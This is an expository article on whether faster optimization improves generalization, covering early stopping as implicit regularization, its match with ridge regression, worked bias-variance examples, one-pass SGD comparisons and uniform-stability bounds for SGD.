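# Does faster optimization improve generalization? Early stopping and training time as regularization

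## What the optimizer minimizes and what the learner wants

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to a sample of examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them, and people then use the model on examples outside the sample. The algorithm changes the model's parameters step by step to reduce the average error on the sample, called the training error. Users want low error on the new examples. The two errors usually fall together at first. Later, the training error can keep falling while the error on new examples levels off or rises, because any sample contains accidents (a wrong label, an odd photograph) that will not recur, and the algorithm can lower the training error by fitting those as well.

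Early stopping means ending training before the error on the sample has converged and keeping the model reached by then. It is a form of regularization, which steers a learning algorithm toward some solutions rather than others. An explicit regularizer adds a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes, whereas early stopping leaves that quantity unchanged and regularizes through the length of training. So a faster optimizer need not be a better one. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, pointed out that it is unclear whether the fastest optimizer is best for learning until someone analyses its speed and generalization together.

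### Risk on the sample and risk on new data

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, which come independently from some unknown distribution, w for the model's parameters, and ℓ(w; z) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on example z. The *empirical risk* is the average loss on the training sample:

R̂(w) = (1/n) · (ℓ(w; z₁) + … + ℓ(w; zₙ))

The *population risk* is the expected loss on a new example z from the same distribution:

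R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)]

An optimizer can compute R̂ but not R, since nobody knows the distribution. Researchers estimate R on a validation or test set, which contains examples held back from training. The *generalization gap* is the difference R(w) − R̂(w). An *empirical risk minimizer*, ŵ, is any parameter setting with the lowest empirical risk (a large model can have infinitely many). The *excess risk* of w is R(w) − R(w°), where w° is the setting with the lowest population risk that the model class can reach.

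Papers use these names inconsistently, so a reader comparing them has to check each paper's definitions. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call the gap "generalization error" and give it the opposite sign. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the gap is also sometimes called "excess risk". Other writers use "generalization error" for the population risk itself.

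By the definition of the gap, R(w) = R̂(w) + gap, so once optimization has made the empirical risk small, only the gap remains to be controlled. But the two terms are not independent. According to *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017), it is generally impossible to minimize both at once, so every learning algorithm has to trade one against the other.

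### How the optimizers work

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the empirical risk, which is the direction in which the risk rises fastest, and moves the parameters the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇R̂(wₜ)

The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far each step goes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on one random example or a small batch, so each step is noisier but takes far less computation. An epoch is one pass through the training sample.

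Momentum mixes earlier gradients into the current step. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) writes the heavy-ball form with a running sum mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + gₜ of the gradients gₜ, where β is between 0 and 1, and the optimizer steps along that sum to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ. Nesterov's form takes an ordinary gradient step to a point uₜ and then moves a little further, to wₜ₊₁ = uₜ + β(uₜ − uₜ₋₁). *Acceleration* means using either form to lower the empirical risk in fewer steps.

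Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix to take larger steps in directions where plain gradient descent moves slowly. Adam, a widely used optimizer, does a simple version of this, with a separate scale for each parameter. Designers of preconditioners have traditionally aimed for faster convergence, as *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) observes, although the final goal is good performance on unseen data.

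### What a lower training error guarantees

Let w now be the model that an optimizer returns after some number of steps. Chen and colleagues bound its expected excess risk in three lines:

E[R(w) − R(w°)] = E[R(w) − R̂(w)] + E[R̂(w) − R̂(w°)]

= E[R(w) − R̂(w)] + E[R̂(w) − R̂(ŵ)] + E[R̂(ŵ) − R̂(w°)]

≤ E[R(w) − R̂(w)] + E[R̂(w) − R̂(ŵ)]

The first line holds because w° does not depend on the sample, so its expected empirical risk equals its population risk. The second line adds and subtracts R̂(ŵ). The third drops the last term, which cannot be positive because no setting has a lower empirical risk than ŵ. The remaining terms are the expected generalization gap and the expected *optimization error*, the amount by which the returned model's empirical risk exceeds the minimum.

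A faster optimizer drives the optimization error toward zero sooner, but the derivation does not rule out the gap growing in the meantime. A growing gap does not prove that the model is getting worse, however, because the derivation gives only an upper bound and the term it drops can be large.

The papers also measure optimization error differently. Lei and colleagues stop at the first line and compare the returned model with w° instead of ŵ, which gives an exact equality and an optimization error that can be negative. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, by Bottou and Bousquet, uses the difference in population risk, E[R(w) − R(ŵ)]. This difference is negative whenever an unfinished run predicts better, on average, than a finished one, which is exactly when early stopping helps.

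### Two senses of "generalizes better"

Saying that one training method "generalizes better" than another can mean that it has a smaller generalization gap or that it reaches a lower population risk. The two criteria can rank methods differently, even in a problem with a single parameter. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* introduces SGD with the example of estimating a mean. The model is one number w, the loss on an observed value y is ½(w − y)², and the empirical risk minimizer is the sample mean. Suppose the values have variance 4, the sample contains four of them, and training starts from w = 0. One gradient step of size 0.5 then moves w halfway to the sample mean. Averaged over all possible samples, the risks are as follows.

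| True mean | Model | Empirical risk | Gap | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | untrained | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| 10 | one step | 14.125 | 0.5 | 14.625 |
| 10 | converged | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | untrained | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | one step | 1.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | converged | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The untrained model has no gap at all. It has made no use of the sample, so it does exactly as badly there as anywhere else. Judged by the gap it wins in both halves of the table, and when the true mean is 10 that verdict is absurd. Judged by the empirical risk, the converged model wins in both halves. That is right when the true mean is 10 and wrong when it is 1, where the signal is weak next to the noise and the halfway model predicts best. The gap grows by the same amounts in both cases, so it gives no hint of which case one is in. (The lowest possible population risk is 2 throughout. The converged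 model's excess risk is therefore 0.5, while the three-line bound allows it 1.)

Large networks can show an extreme form of the same disagreement. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the experimenters replace every training label with a random one. The optimizer still brings the training loss to zero, but the network's test error is 90%, the same as random guessing. An untrained network that guesses at random also errs about 90% of the time, on both the training and test photographs. The two networks are equally useless on new photographs, even though the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points for the trained network, the largest possible at that test error, and about zero for the untrained one.

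*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) points out that when a network fits its training data perfectly, decomposing its test error into training error plus the generalization gap gives test error = 0 + test error, so explaining the gap is the same as explaining the test error. A user of the model cares about population risk. To draw conclusions about it from a result about the gap, one also needs a result about the empirical risk.

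### Senses of "faster"

"Faster" can mean several things. In *Survey of Optimizers*, Xu (2026) lists several budgets on which one optimizer can beat another, including training examples, gradient evaluations, arithmetic operations and wall-clock time, and warns that they support different claims. For example, a method that preconditions whole weight matrices might need 20% fewer training tokens (the word fragments that language models train on) but take 5% longer per step.

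A faster optimizer may take fewer steps or less computing time. The AlgoPerf benchmark can be used to compare these two measures because it runs many optimizers on the same hardware and the same nine tasks. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) scored 13 entries by computing time and then by number of steps. Entries with slow steps, including one implementation of the matrix-based optimizer Muon, scored slightly better by number of steps. The comparison probably understates the difference, because a run that exceeded its time limit counted as a failure on both scores.

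An optimizer's ranking also depends on the target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, another implementation of Muon rose from sixth place to first. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) similarly warns that an optimizer may lower a language model's loss quickly early on and still end at a worse final loss. AlgoPerf's targets are scores on validation data, such as an error rate of about 22.6% on one image task. A winning entry has reached good predictions sooner, but it has not necessarily reached a low empirical risk sooner, so its win cannot show that the second leads to the first.

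If training uses each example only once, every step uses data new to the model, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that one can then regard SGD as minimizing the population risk directly. An optimizer that needs fewer fresh examples therefore makes faster progress on the risk the learner wants to reduce, which is not assured for an optimizer that makes faster progress per step on reused examples.

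Computing time can also be traded for fresh examples, and this can reverse the ranking of optimizers. Bottou and Bousquet compared gradient descent with SGD on linear models with convex losses. Near the minimum, each further tenfold cut in the optimization error takes gradient descent a fixed number of extra steps, whereas SGD needs ten times as many steps. But an SGD step takes the same time however large the sample is, while a gradient descent step has to go through the whole sample. When data are plentiful and computing time is the limit, SGD can use the saved time on more examples, and there is little point in minimizing the empirical risk far more precisely than the sample estimates the expected risk. They concluded that stochastic methods gave the best generalization "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". Their calculation compares upper bounds for large problems, not measured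 errors, so it is weaker evidence than that sentence suggests, but the mechanism is sound. The advantage disappears when the number of examples is the limit.

Training time, in the technical sense, is the sum of the step sizes taken so far, which *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats as the elapsed time of the optimization. In the example of the mean, ten steps of size 0.05 and fifty steps of size 0.01 both give a training time of 0.5. The ten steps move the model 40% of the way to the sample mean, and the fifty steps move it 39.5% of the way. The shorter run saves four fifths of the computation and ends at nearly the same model, with nearly the same risk.

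With momentum β = 0.9 and a steady gradient, the heavy-ball sum builds up to ten times the current gradient, so the model moves up to ten times as far in the same nominal training time. Preconditioning speeds up some directions relative to others, so a preconditioned run can pass through models that plain gradient descent never reaches at any step size or stopping point.

### Four answers

Researchers have given four main answers to how training speed and convergence affect performance on new data. One is to stop before convergence, because a partly trained model resembles the solution of an explicitly penalized problem such as ridge regression (Paik and colleagues prove a general version of this). Another is to take few steps, because, as Hardt and colleagues argue, a short run cannot depend much on any single training example, which keeps the gap between training and test error small. A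 third is to learn fast from fresh data, since Nakkiran and colleagues find that image classifiers that learn quickly from an unlimited stream of examples also do well when they train repeatedly on a limited set. The last is to train to convergence, because gradient descent favors particular empirical risk minimizers. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared loss from a start at zero, it converges to the minimizer with the smallest coefficients, which can predict well.

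In much of ordinary practice, the four give compatible advice. They differ on acceleration, which reduces the number of steps, but Lei and colleagues recall a conjecture by Hardt, Recht and Singer that momentum may speed up training and harm generalization. They also differ on label noise, the part of the labels that cannot be predicted from the inputs. Some would stop early, while others would fit every example, including those with wrong labels. The argument from fresh examples is harder to apply when data are repeated, because it must also cover the second epoch and the hundredth. Two optimizers can also reach the same empirical risk at different parameters, in which case neither the speed nor the final training loss shows which model is better. Anyone who stops early also has to choose when to stop and which measure to base that choice on.

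## The case for stopping before convergence

Linear regression with squared loss has an exact formula for the model that gradient descent reaches at every moment of training, so the argument for stopping early needs no approximations in this case. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Some rotation of the input axes always makes the features uncorrelated in the sample. Each new axis, or direction, has its own variance s (the average squared value of the inputs along it, if they have mean zero) and its own coefficient w.

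### Training time as a limit on capacity

Take the loss to be half the squared error. Along one direction the empirical risk is then a constant plus ½s(w − ŵ)², where ŵ is the coefficient of the empirical risk minimizer. The slope of this curve is s(w − ŵ), so a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance from w to ŵ by 1 − ηs. Starting from zero, k steps give

w = [1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ] · ŵ

When the steps are small, (1 − ηs)ᵏ is close to exp(−st), where t = ηk is the training time. In the limit of infinitely small steps, which researchers call gradient flow, the coefficient at time t is

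w(t) = [1 − exp(−st)] · ŵ

The bracketed term is the spectral filter of gradient flow, the fraction of ŵ that training has reached by time t. This fraction is about 63% in a direction of variance 1/t, over 99% where the variance is five times larger, and under 10% where it is ten times smaller. Roughly, a run of length t fits the directions with variance above 1/t and leaves the other coefficients near zero. The number of coefficients stays fixed, but the effective number grows with training time, much as if features were being added one by one in order of variance.

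Whether this limit is useful depends on the noise in the labels. Let w° be the true coefficient, σ² the variance of the label noise and n the number of examples. Then ŵ equals w° plus a random error of variance σ²/(ns). The error is large in low-variance directions, because examples that hardly differ along a direction carry little information about its coefficient. If a method fits a fraction g of ŵ, its expected excess risk from that direction, counted in plain squared error, is

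s · w°² · (1 − g)² + (σ²/n) · g²

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from signal the method has not yet fitted, and the second is the variance, which comes from noise it has fitted. Training moves g from 0 to 1, so the bias falls and the variance rises throughout. If the sample covariance of the inputs equals the population covariance, summing both terms over all directions gives the total excess risk.

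The best fraction to fit is s·w°² / (s·w°² + σ²/n), which is below 1 whenever there is noise. At g = 1 the bias term is flat while the variance term is still increasing, so stopping slightly short of the empirical risk minimizer always lowers the excess risk. Some finite stopping time is therefore better than convergence, though the improvement may be small.

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, proved a version for ordinary discrete steps and arbitrary inputs. They averaged over random true coefficients and assumed that no step is larger than one over the largest variance. If the step-size schedule would eventually fit the data closely enough, training beyond some finite step never gives a better model. A constant step size always meets this condition when the labels are noisy, but a schedule whose steps shrink so fast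 that their sum stays finite may not, because it already limits the training time.

### The match with ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty ½λw² to the empirical risk and then minimizes the sum exactly. Setting the slope s(w − ŵ) + λw to zero gives

w = [s / (s + λ)] · ŵ

Ridge regression is also a spectral filter, and with λ = 1/t it becomes st/(1 + st), so both filters depend only on the product st. Both are close to st when st is small and close to 1 when it is large. At st = 1, gradient flow has fitted 63% and ridge 50%, and at st = 10, gradient flow has fitted 99.995% and ridge 91%. Gradient flow always fits more at the matched penalty, so it has less bias and more variance in every direction.

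No choice of λ makes the two filters equal in all directions at once. But a stopped run does solve a penalized problem exactly if the penalty may vary from one direction to the next. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derived the strength it needs in a direction of variance s:

λ(s) = s / (exp(st) − 1)

Stopping training at time t amounts to a ridge penalty that is close to 1/t in low-variance directions and close to zero in high-variance directions.

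The equivalence does not require small or constant steps. Sonthalia and colleagues showed that a run from zero with almost any schedule of step sizes ends at the solution of such a generalized ridge problem. Very large steps overshoot ŵ in some directions, and the matching penalty in those directions can be negative. They also proved a partial converse, that a single gradient step reaches the ordinary ridge solution if each direction has its own step size, 1/(s + λ). This step is preconditioned, so the choice of preconditioner can regularize the solution as training time does for plain gradient descent.

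### A worked example

Suppose there are two independent directions, with variances 1 and 0.01 and true coefficients 1 and 0.5. Let the noise variance σ² be 1 and the number of examples n be 100, so σ²/n is 0.01, and assume the sample covariance equals the true covariance. The formula above gives these values, rounded to four decimals.

| Model | Fitted at variance 1 | Fitted at variance 0.01 | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
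|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0% | 0% | 1.0025 | 0 | 1.0025 |
| t = 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.1378 | 0.0040 | 0.1418 |
| t = 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 0.0024 | 0.0098 | 0.0122 |
| t = 22 | 100% | 20% | 0.0016 | 0.0104 | 0.0120 |
| t = 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.0003 | 0.0140 | 0.0143 |
| converged | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| ridge, λ = 1/22 | 96% | 18% | 0.0036 | 0.0095 | 0.0130 |
| ridge, best λ (0.023) | 98% | 30% | 0.0017 | 0.0105 | 0.0122 |

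The best stopping time is about t = 22, where the excess risk is 40% lower than that of the converged model. Stopping there also takes less computation. With a step size of 0.5, reaching t = 22 takes 44 steps, while fitting 99% of the weak direction takes about 920. Almost all of the improvement over the untrained model comes before t = 5, and the excess risk hardly changes from then until t = 22, so stopping about four times too early does little harm.

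At t = 22 the model has learned only a fifth of the coefficient in the weak direction, although the signal there is real. Fitting any direction completely adds 0.01 to the variance, while ignoring this one entirely would add only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the error.

That reasoning depends on the weak direction having a modest coefficient. If its true coefficient were 10 instead of 0.5, its signal would be worth 1, and stopping at t = 22 would leave an excess risk of about 0.65, compared with 0.02 at convergence. The best stopping time would be about 460, and stopping there would improve on the converged model by less than one percent. Early stopping relies on the assumption that the directions along which the inputs vary most are also the ones that matter for the label. Gradient descent provides no way to check this assumption, and when it is badly wrong, stopping early is far worse than training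 to convergence.

The table also shows why ridge comes a close second here. The ideal penalty for a single direction is (σ²/n)/w°², which is 0.01 for the strong direction and 0.04 for the weak one. Ridge has to use the same penalty for both, and the best compromise is 0.023. Gradient flow stopped at t = 22 imposes a penalty of 0.041 on the weak direction, which is almost ideal, and almost none on the strong one. The missing penalty on the strong direction adds only about 0.0001 to the error, because the ideal filter there is already 99%.

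### From ill-posed equations to learning

Applied mathematicians met this problem before machine learning researchers did, when they tried to recover causes from measured effects, such as a sharp image from a blurred one. Blurring almost wipes out fine detail, so undoing it means dividing by very small numbers, which turns slight measurement errors into large errors in the answer. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed. A standard remedy is the Landweber iteration, which is gradient descent on the squared error, stopped before it converges. The iteration first recovers the coarse features of the image, which correspond to high-variance directions, and the amplified noise appears later.

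Ali and colleagues trace early-stopped Landweber iterations back at least to work by Strand in 1974, and early stopping in neural network training to a 1989 paper by Morgan and Bourlard. Users of Landweber iterations often follow the discrepancy principle, which ends the run when the training error falls to the level of the measurement noise, on the reasoning that any closer fit would fit noise. Sonthalia and colleagues point out that this field usually measures success by how well a method recovers the underlying signal rather than how well it predicts on new inputs, so its stopping rules serve a slightly different goal. In the early 2000s several statisticians analysed early stopping for boosting, a method that builds a predictor by adding many small corrections.

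*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) gives a general analysis of early stopping for learning from random examples. It studies regression with kernels, where the model is a combination of similarity scores between a new input and the training inputs. The analysis compares the actual run, which descends the empirical risk, with an ideal run that also starts at zero but descends the population risk and converges to the true regression function. The two runs stay close early on but separate as the effects of the sample's random peculiarities build up, and the actual run usually ends at a function that fits the sample exactly and does badly elsewhere. The error of the actual run is at most the distance between the two runs plus the distance from the ideal run to the true regression function. The first distance grows with time and the second shrinks,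 so a good stopping rule balances them.

With m examples and step sizes proportional to 1/(k + 1)^θ at step k, where 0 ≤ θ < 1, they stop after about m^(1/((2r + 2)(1 − θ))) steps. The number r measures how strongly the target function is concentrated in the high-variance directions. For r = 1 and 10,000 examples, the rule gives 10 steps at a constant step size (θ = 0) and 100 steps when the step size shrinks like one over the square root of the step number (θ = ½). The guaranteed error falls at the same rate in m either way, because the training time at the stopping point, measured as the sum of the step sizes, is of the same order. In this setting, a faster schedule therefore generalizes at the same rate, provided that the user stops it correspondingly earlier.

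Yao and colleagues acknowledged that their rates were not the best possible. The rule also requires r, which a practitioner does not know. Their main argument for early stopping over ridge was that it avoids *saturation*. Beyond a certain value of r, the guarantees for ridge stop improving, while those for stopped gradient descent keep getting better. But they were comparing upper bounds, so the difference could have been an artefact of the proofs.

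### A factor of 1.69

Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow stopped at time t has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, for every t. The proof bounds bias and variance separately. Gradient flow leaves a fraction exp(−st) unfitted, which is never larger than ridge's 1/(1 + st), so its bias is never larger either. It fits the remaining 1 − exp(−st), which is at most 1.2985 times ridge's st/(1 + st), so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's.

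The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the inputs and that the noise is uncorrelated with constant variance, but it makes no assumption about the inputs. For errors in the coefficients and in predictions at the training inputs, the bound holds whatever the true coefficients are. For predictions at new inputs, which matter most to a user, it holds only on average over true coefficients drawn from a distribution that is the same in every direction. The directions in the sample do not line up with those in the population, so errors in different directions interact, and the paper leaves open whether the bound holds for fixed coefficients.

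When each method has its best tuning, the risk of stopped gradient flow, averaged in the same way, is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. Both bounds look pessimistic. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, Ali and colleagues found that the ratio never exceeded 1.22 along the matched paths, and that the two minimum risks differed by less than half a percent. When they matched the methods by the size of the fitted coefficients instead of by λ = 1/t, the largest ratio was 1.005.

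### Where stopping early does better than ridge

An average that favors no direction hides the cases in which gradient descent and ridge regression differ most. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) let the typical size of the true coefficients vary freely across directions, though for technical reasons they still treat the coefficients as random and uncorrelated. They proved that for every ridge penalty there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's excess risk on new inputs is at most a constant times that of ridge. The constant can be larger than 1.69 and depends on how heavy the inputs' tails are and on the signal-to-noise ratio. The proof also requires stronger assumptions about the inputs, which must be independent across directions after each direction is rescaled to unit variance.

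The reverse does not hold. In some problems, even the best-tuned ridge penalty leaves an excess risk that is larger by a power of the sample size n, which Wu and colleagues call polynomially worse. They found that when the i-th largest variance falls like i^(−a) and the target has concentration r, as defined above, the excess risk falls as a power of 1/n. The table gives the exponent for a = 2, with each method at its best tuning on the hardest problem in the class, ignoring logarithmic factors.

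| Signal concentration | Ridge | One-pass SGD | Stopped gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| r = 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Stopped gradient descent has the best possible exponent in every row, and for all other values of a > 1 and r ≥ 0. Ridge falls behind once r exceeds 1, which confirms that the limitation Yao and colleagues had inferred from upper bounds is a property of the method itself. The two-direction example shows why. At λ = 1/22, ridge leaves 4% of the strong direction unfitted, while gradient flow at t = 22 leaves less than a billionth. When nearly all the signal lies in the strong directions, the unfitted part dominates the error. Ridge can reduce it only by lowering λ, which fits more noise in the weak directions.

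At ordinary sample sizes, "polynomially worse" can mean a modest difference. In the last row, the exponents differ by about 0.09, which at a million examples amounts to a factor of 3.4 if the constants are equal. The theory doesn't specify the constants, so they may differ.

### One pass over the data

The table also covers stochastic gradient descent that uses each example exactly once. Wu and colleagues analysed a version that repeatedly halves its step size and keeps the final model. The number of examples fixes the number of steps, and the step size must stay small enough for training to be stable, so training time cannot grow much beyond a multiple of n. When the signal extends far into the low-variance directions, as in the first row, the single pass ends before the model has learned all it could from the data. Full gradient descent can reuse the same examples for as long as it needs.

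One-pass SGD does far better than gradient descent on some specially constructed problems, even though gradient descent can always stop sooner. These problems have one useful direction, with variance n^(−0.9) and a true coefficient of n^0.45. They also have at least n² useless directions, each with tiny variance, which together have a variance of about 1. The excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2) for any step size and stopping time, while that of one-pass SGD is at most of order (log n)/n.

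Because the useless directions far outnumber the examples, gradient descent can fit part of the labels using accidental patterns in those directions, and that part never contributes to the useful coefficient. This acts like an extra ridge penalty of about 1/n, which no amount of training removes. In a single pass, accidental patterns picked up from one example barely help predict the next, so each new error keeps correcting the useful coefficient. The result holds even if the labels contain no noise, so gradient descent's poor performance in this problem has nothing to do with stopping too late.

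This construction proves that such cases exist, but it does not describe ordinary data. One pass learns the useful direction well only when n × n^(−0.9) = n^0.1 is large, and with a million examples it is about 4. Wu and colleagues also identified a broad class of problems in which suitably stopped gradient descent is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor. In these problems, the variances fall off quickly and without abrupt gaps, as they do under the power laws i^(−a) with a above 1. In linear regression as a whole, though, neither method dominates the other.

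### When a tuned penalty beats the best stopping time

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, seem to contradict Wu and colleagues. They studied how the error on new inputs changes with the number of gradient descent steps on the ridge objective, which includes the penalty. They assume that the true coefficients are random, uncorrelated and of the same expected size in every direction. Under that assumption, gradient descent, with or without a penalty, never has lower error at any step than optimally tuned ridge regression. Without the penalty, its error is always strictly higher, except in degenerate cases such as when all the nonzero sample variances are equal.

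Without the penalty, the error falls and then rises again, so there is a best moment to stop. With a penalty at or above the optimal level, and steps that are not too large, the expected error on new inputs falls at every step until convergence, because the bias always shrinks faster than the variance grows. Early stopping then becomes, in the paper's word, "superfluous", and the best strategy is to fix the penalty and train for as long as the computing budget allows.

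This is compatible with the result of Wu and colleagues because the assumptions differ in two ways. First, Wu and colleagues ignore constant factors, while Stark and Steinberger count any difference, however small. In their setting the difference cannot be large, since the bound of Ali and colleagues limits the disadvantage of optimal stopping to 22%, and it was below half a percent in that simulation. Second, the assumptions about the signal differ. The ideal penalty for a direction is (σ²/n)/w°², so if all coefficients have the same typical size, a single λ suits every direction and ridge is the ideal method. If the coefficients are larger in the high-variance directions, the ideal penalty is smaller there, and stopped gradient descent comes closer to it. Stark and Steinberger acknowledge that their results fail when the true coefficients line up with the direction of largest variance.

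With the worked example's original coefficients, early stopping slightly outperforms ridge, with an excess risk of 0.0120 compared with 0.0122. Lowering the first coefficient from 1 to 0.5, so that both are equal, reverses the ranking. The ideal penalty is then 0.04 in both directions, and ridge reaches an excess risk of 0.0116, while the best stopping time gives 0.0120. Both differences are small compared with the converged, unpenalized model's excess risk of 0.0200. This example suggests that having some regularization matters much more than whether it comes from a penalty or early stopping.

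A short run of gradient descent also takes much less computation than an exact ridge fit. With n examples and p coefficients, one step takes on the order of np operations, while solving the ridge problem exactly takes np times the smaller of n and p. Tuned ridge also needs the right λ, which depends on the noise level and the signal strength. Stark and Steinberger estimate both from the data, which is much faster than cross-validating many candidate penalties. But the estimate takes about as much computation as one exact ridge fit, so their method is no faster than solving the ridge problem once.

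Their theorem matters more to the question of speed than the few percent at stake, because it shows that the problem with convergence comes from the objective. A faster optimizer only means the user should stop sooner if the objective has no penalty. But with a well-chosen penalty, every step toward the minimizer improves predictions on average, so it is better to get there faster.

### Beyond least squares

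Other losses do not split into independent directions with a simple filter for each, so the link to ridge needs a different proof. The "basic inequalities" that Paik and colleagues published in December 2025 provide one for any convex loss whose gradient does not change too abruptly. They compare the trained model with an arbitrary reference point z. If z has a lower empirical risk than the current model, a small enough gradient step brings the parameters closer to z, and the squared distance shrinks by at least 2η times the difference in risk. Adding this up over a run from zero, with training time t, gives

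R̂(w) − R̂(z) ≤ (‖z‖² − ‖w − z‖²) / (2t)

where w is the stopped model and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. Textbook proofs that gradient descent converges take z to be a minimizer and drop the last term. Keeping z free and retaining that term leads to a statement about regularization. With λ = 1/t, it implies

R̂(w) + (λ/4)‖w‖² ≤ min over z of [R̂(z) + λ‖z‖²]

So at every stopping time the model is nearly optimal for a ridge problem, up to a factor of four in the penalty, even though the training objective includes no penalty. Its coefficients can be large only if they lower the empirical risk enough to offset the ridge penalty on their size.

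Paik and colleagues used the first inequality to derive bounds on prediction error for linear regression, logistic regression (for yes-or-no outcomes) and Poisson regression (for counts). At a suitable stopping time, the excess risk is at most of order b√(d/n), up to logarithms, where d is the number of coefficients and b limits the size of the coefficients in the comparison. Their bound for explicit ridge has the same form. The early-stopping bound does not require the model to be correct, but it treats the inputs as fixed, so it concerns new labels at the old inputs. It is also loose, since unregularized least squares already achieves a rate of d/n when the linear model is correct. Paik and colleagues present it as a simple general tool, not the sharpest possible result.

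The same method covers optimizers that measure distance differently. Exponentiated gradient descent, for example, multiplies a set of weights that sum to one by correction factors instead of adding to them. Stopping it early resembles penalizing the weights' divergence from their starting values, and the two coincide at λ = 1/t when the loss is linear in the weights. The penalty that early stopping resembles therefore depends on the optimizer, and the link to ridge is specific to plain gradient descent.

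Wu and colleagues cite a related result that compares the parameters themselves. For every smooth convex problem, the gradient descent and ridge paths stay within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths stays between 0.585 and 3.415. This relationship is much looser than in least squares, and two models 45 degrees apart can make quite different predictions.

All these proofs use convexity, which neural networks lack. But Sonthalia and colleagues note that under some conditions, such as large random initial weights, a network's parameters follow nearly the same path in training as those of a linear model built from the network's initial gradients. While that holds, the filter 1 − exp(−st) applies, where s is now the variance of those gradient features along a direction. It stops applying once training changes the features.

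## The case that fewer steps limit overfitting

The exact match between early stopping and ridge regression holds for linear models, where we can calculate how much training has fitted in each direction. Hardt and colleagues asked a question that applies to any learner, which is how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. If it would hardly change, the model cannot have memorized that example, so it should do about as well on new examples as on old ones. A short run of SGD gives each example few chances to affect the model. They concluded that reducing training time saves computation and "has the important byproduct of decreasing generalization error", by which they mean the gap between training and test error.

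### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff made the idea precise in 2002. Let A(S) be the model that algorithm A returns after training on sample S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε

for every example z and every two samples S and S′ that differ in a single example. The expectation covers only the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which it visits the examples. The samples and z can be as unfavorable as possible.

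To see why stability limits the gap, let S be a random sample and S′ the same sample with its i-th example zᵢ replaced by a fresh one. The model A(S′) was not trained on zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ is the expected population risk. The model A(S) was trained on zᵢ, and its loss on zᵢ, averaged over all i, is the empirical risk. Since S and S′ differ in only one example, by stability these two losses differ by at most ε in expectation, so the expected gap is at most ε in size.

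This result concerns the average over training samples. A particular sample could still have a large gap, as *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) notes, and Hardt and colleagues left that problem open. Other researchers later proved that for losses between 0 and 1 the gap is, with high probability, at most of order ε + 1/√n, ignoring logarithms. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) showed that no general bound can be of smaller order. With 50,000 examples the extra 1/√n is about 0.004, so the average gap is the main concern.

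### Two runs side by side

To prove that SGD is stable, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs with the same starting point and random choices, on samples that differ in one example. They assume that each example's loss is convex, its gradient is never longer than L, and the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. The step size η must be at most 2/M. Let δ be the distance between the two models.

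With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. Because the loss is convex, its gradients don't push the two models apart, and the limit on η keeps the models from overshooting each other, so δ does not grow. In least squares, for example, the update multiplies the difference between the models along a direction of variance s by 1 − ηs, which stays between −1 and 1. With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example that differs between the two samples. Each model then moves by at most ηL, so δ grows by at most 2ηL.

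On average, therefore, δ grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. Two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most Lδ, so adding up the steps gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of the step sizes) = 2L²t/n

where t is the training time. For L = 1 and 50,000 examples, with one example per step, the bound takes these values.

| Step size | Epochs | Training time | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 500 | 0.02 |
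| 0.01 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 25,000 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50,000 | 2 |

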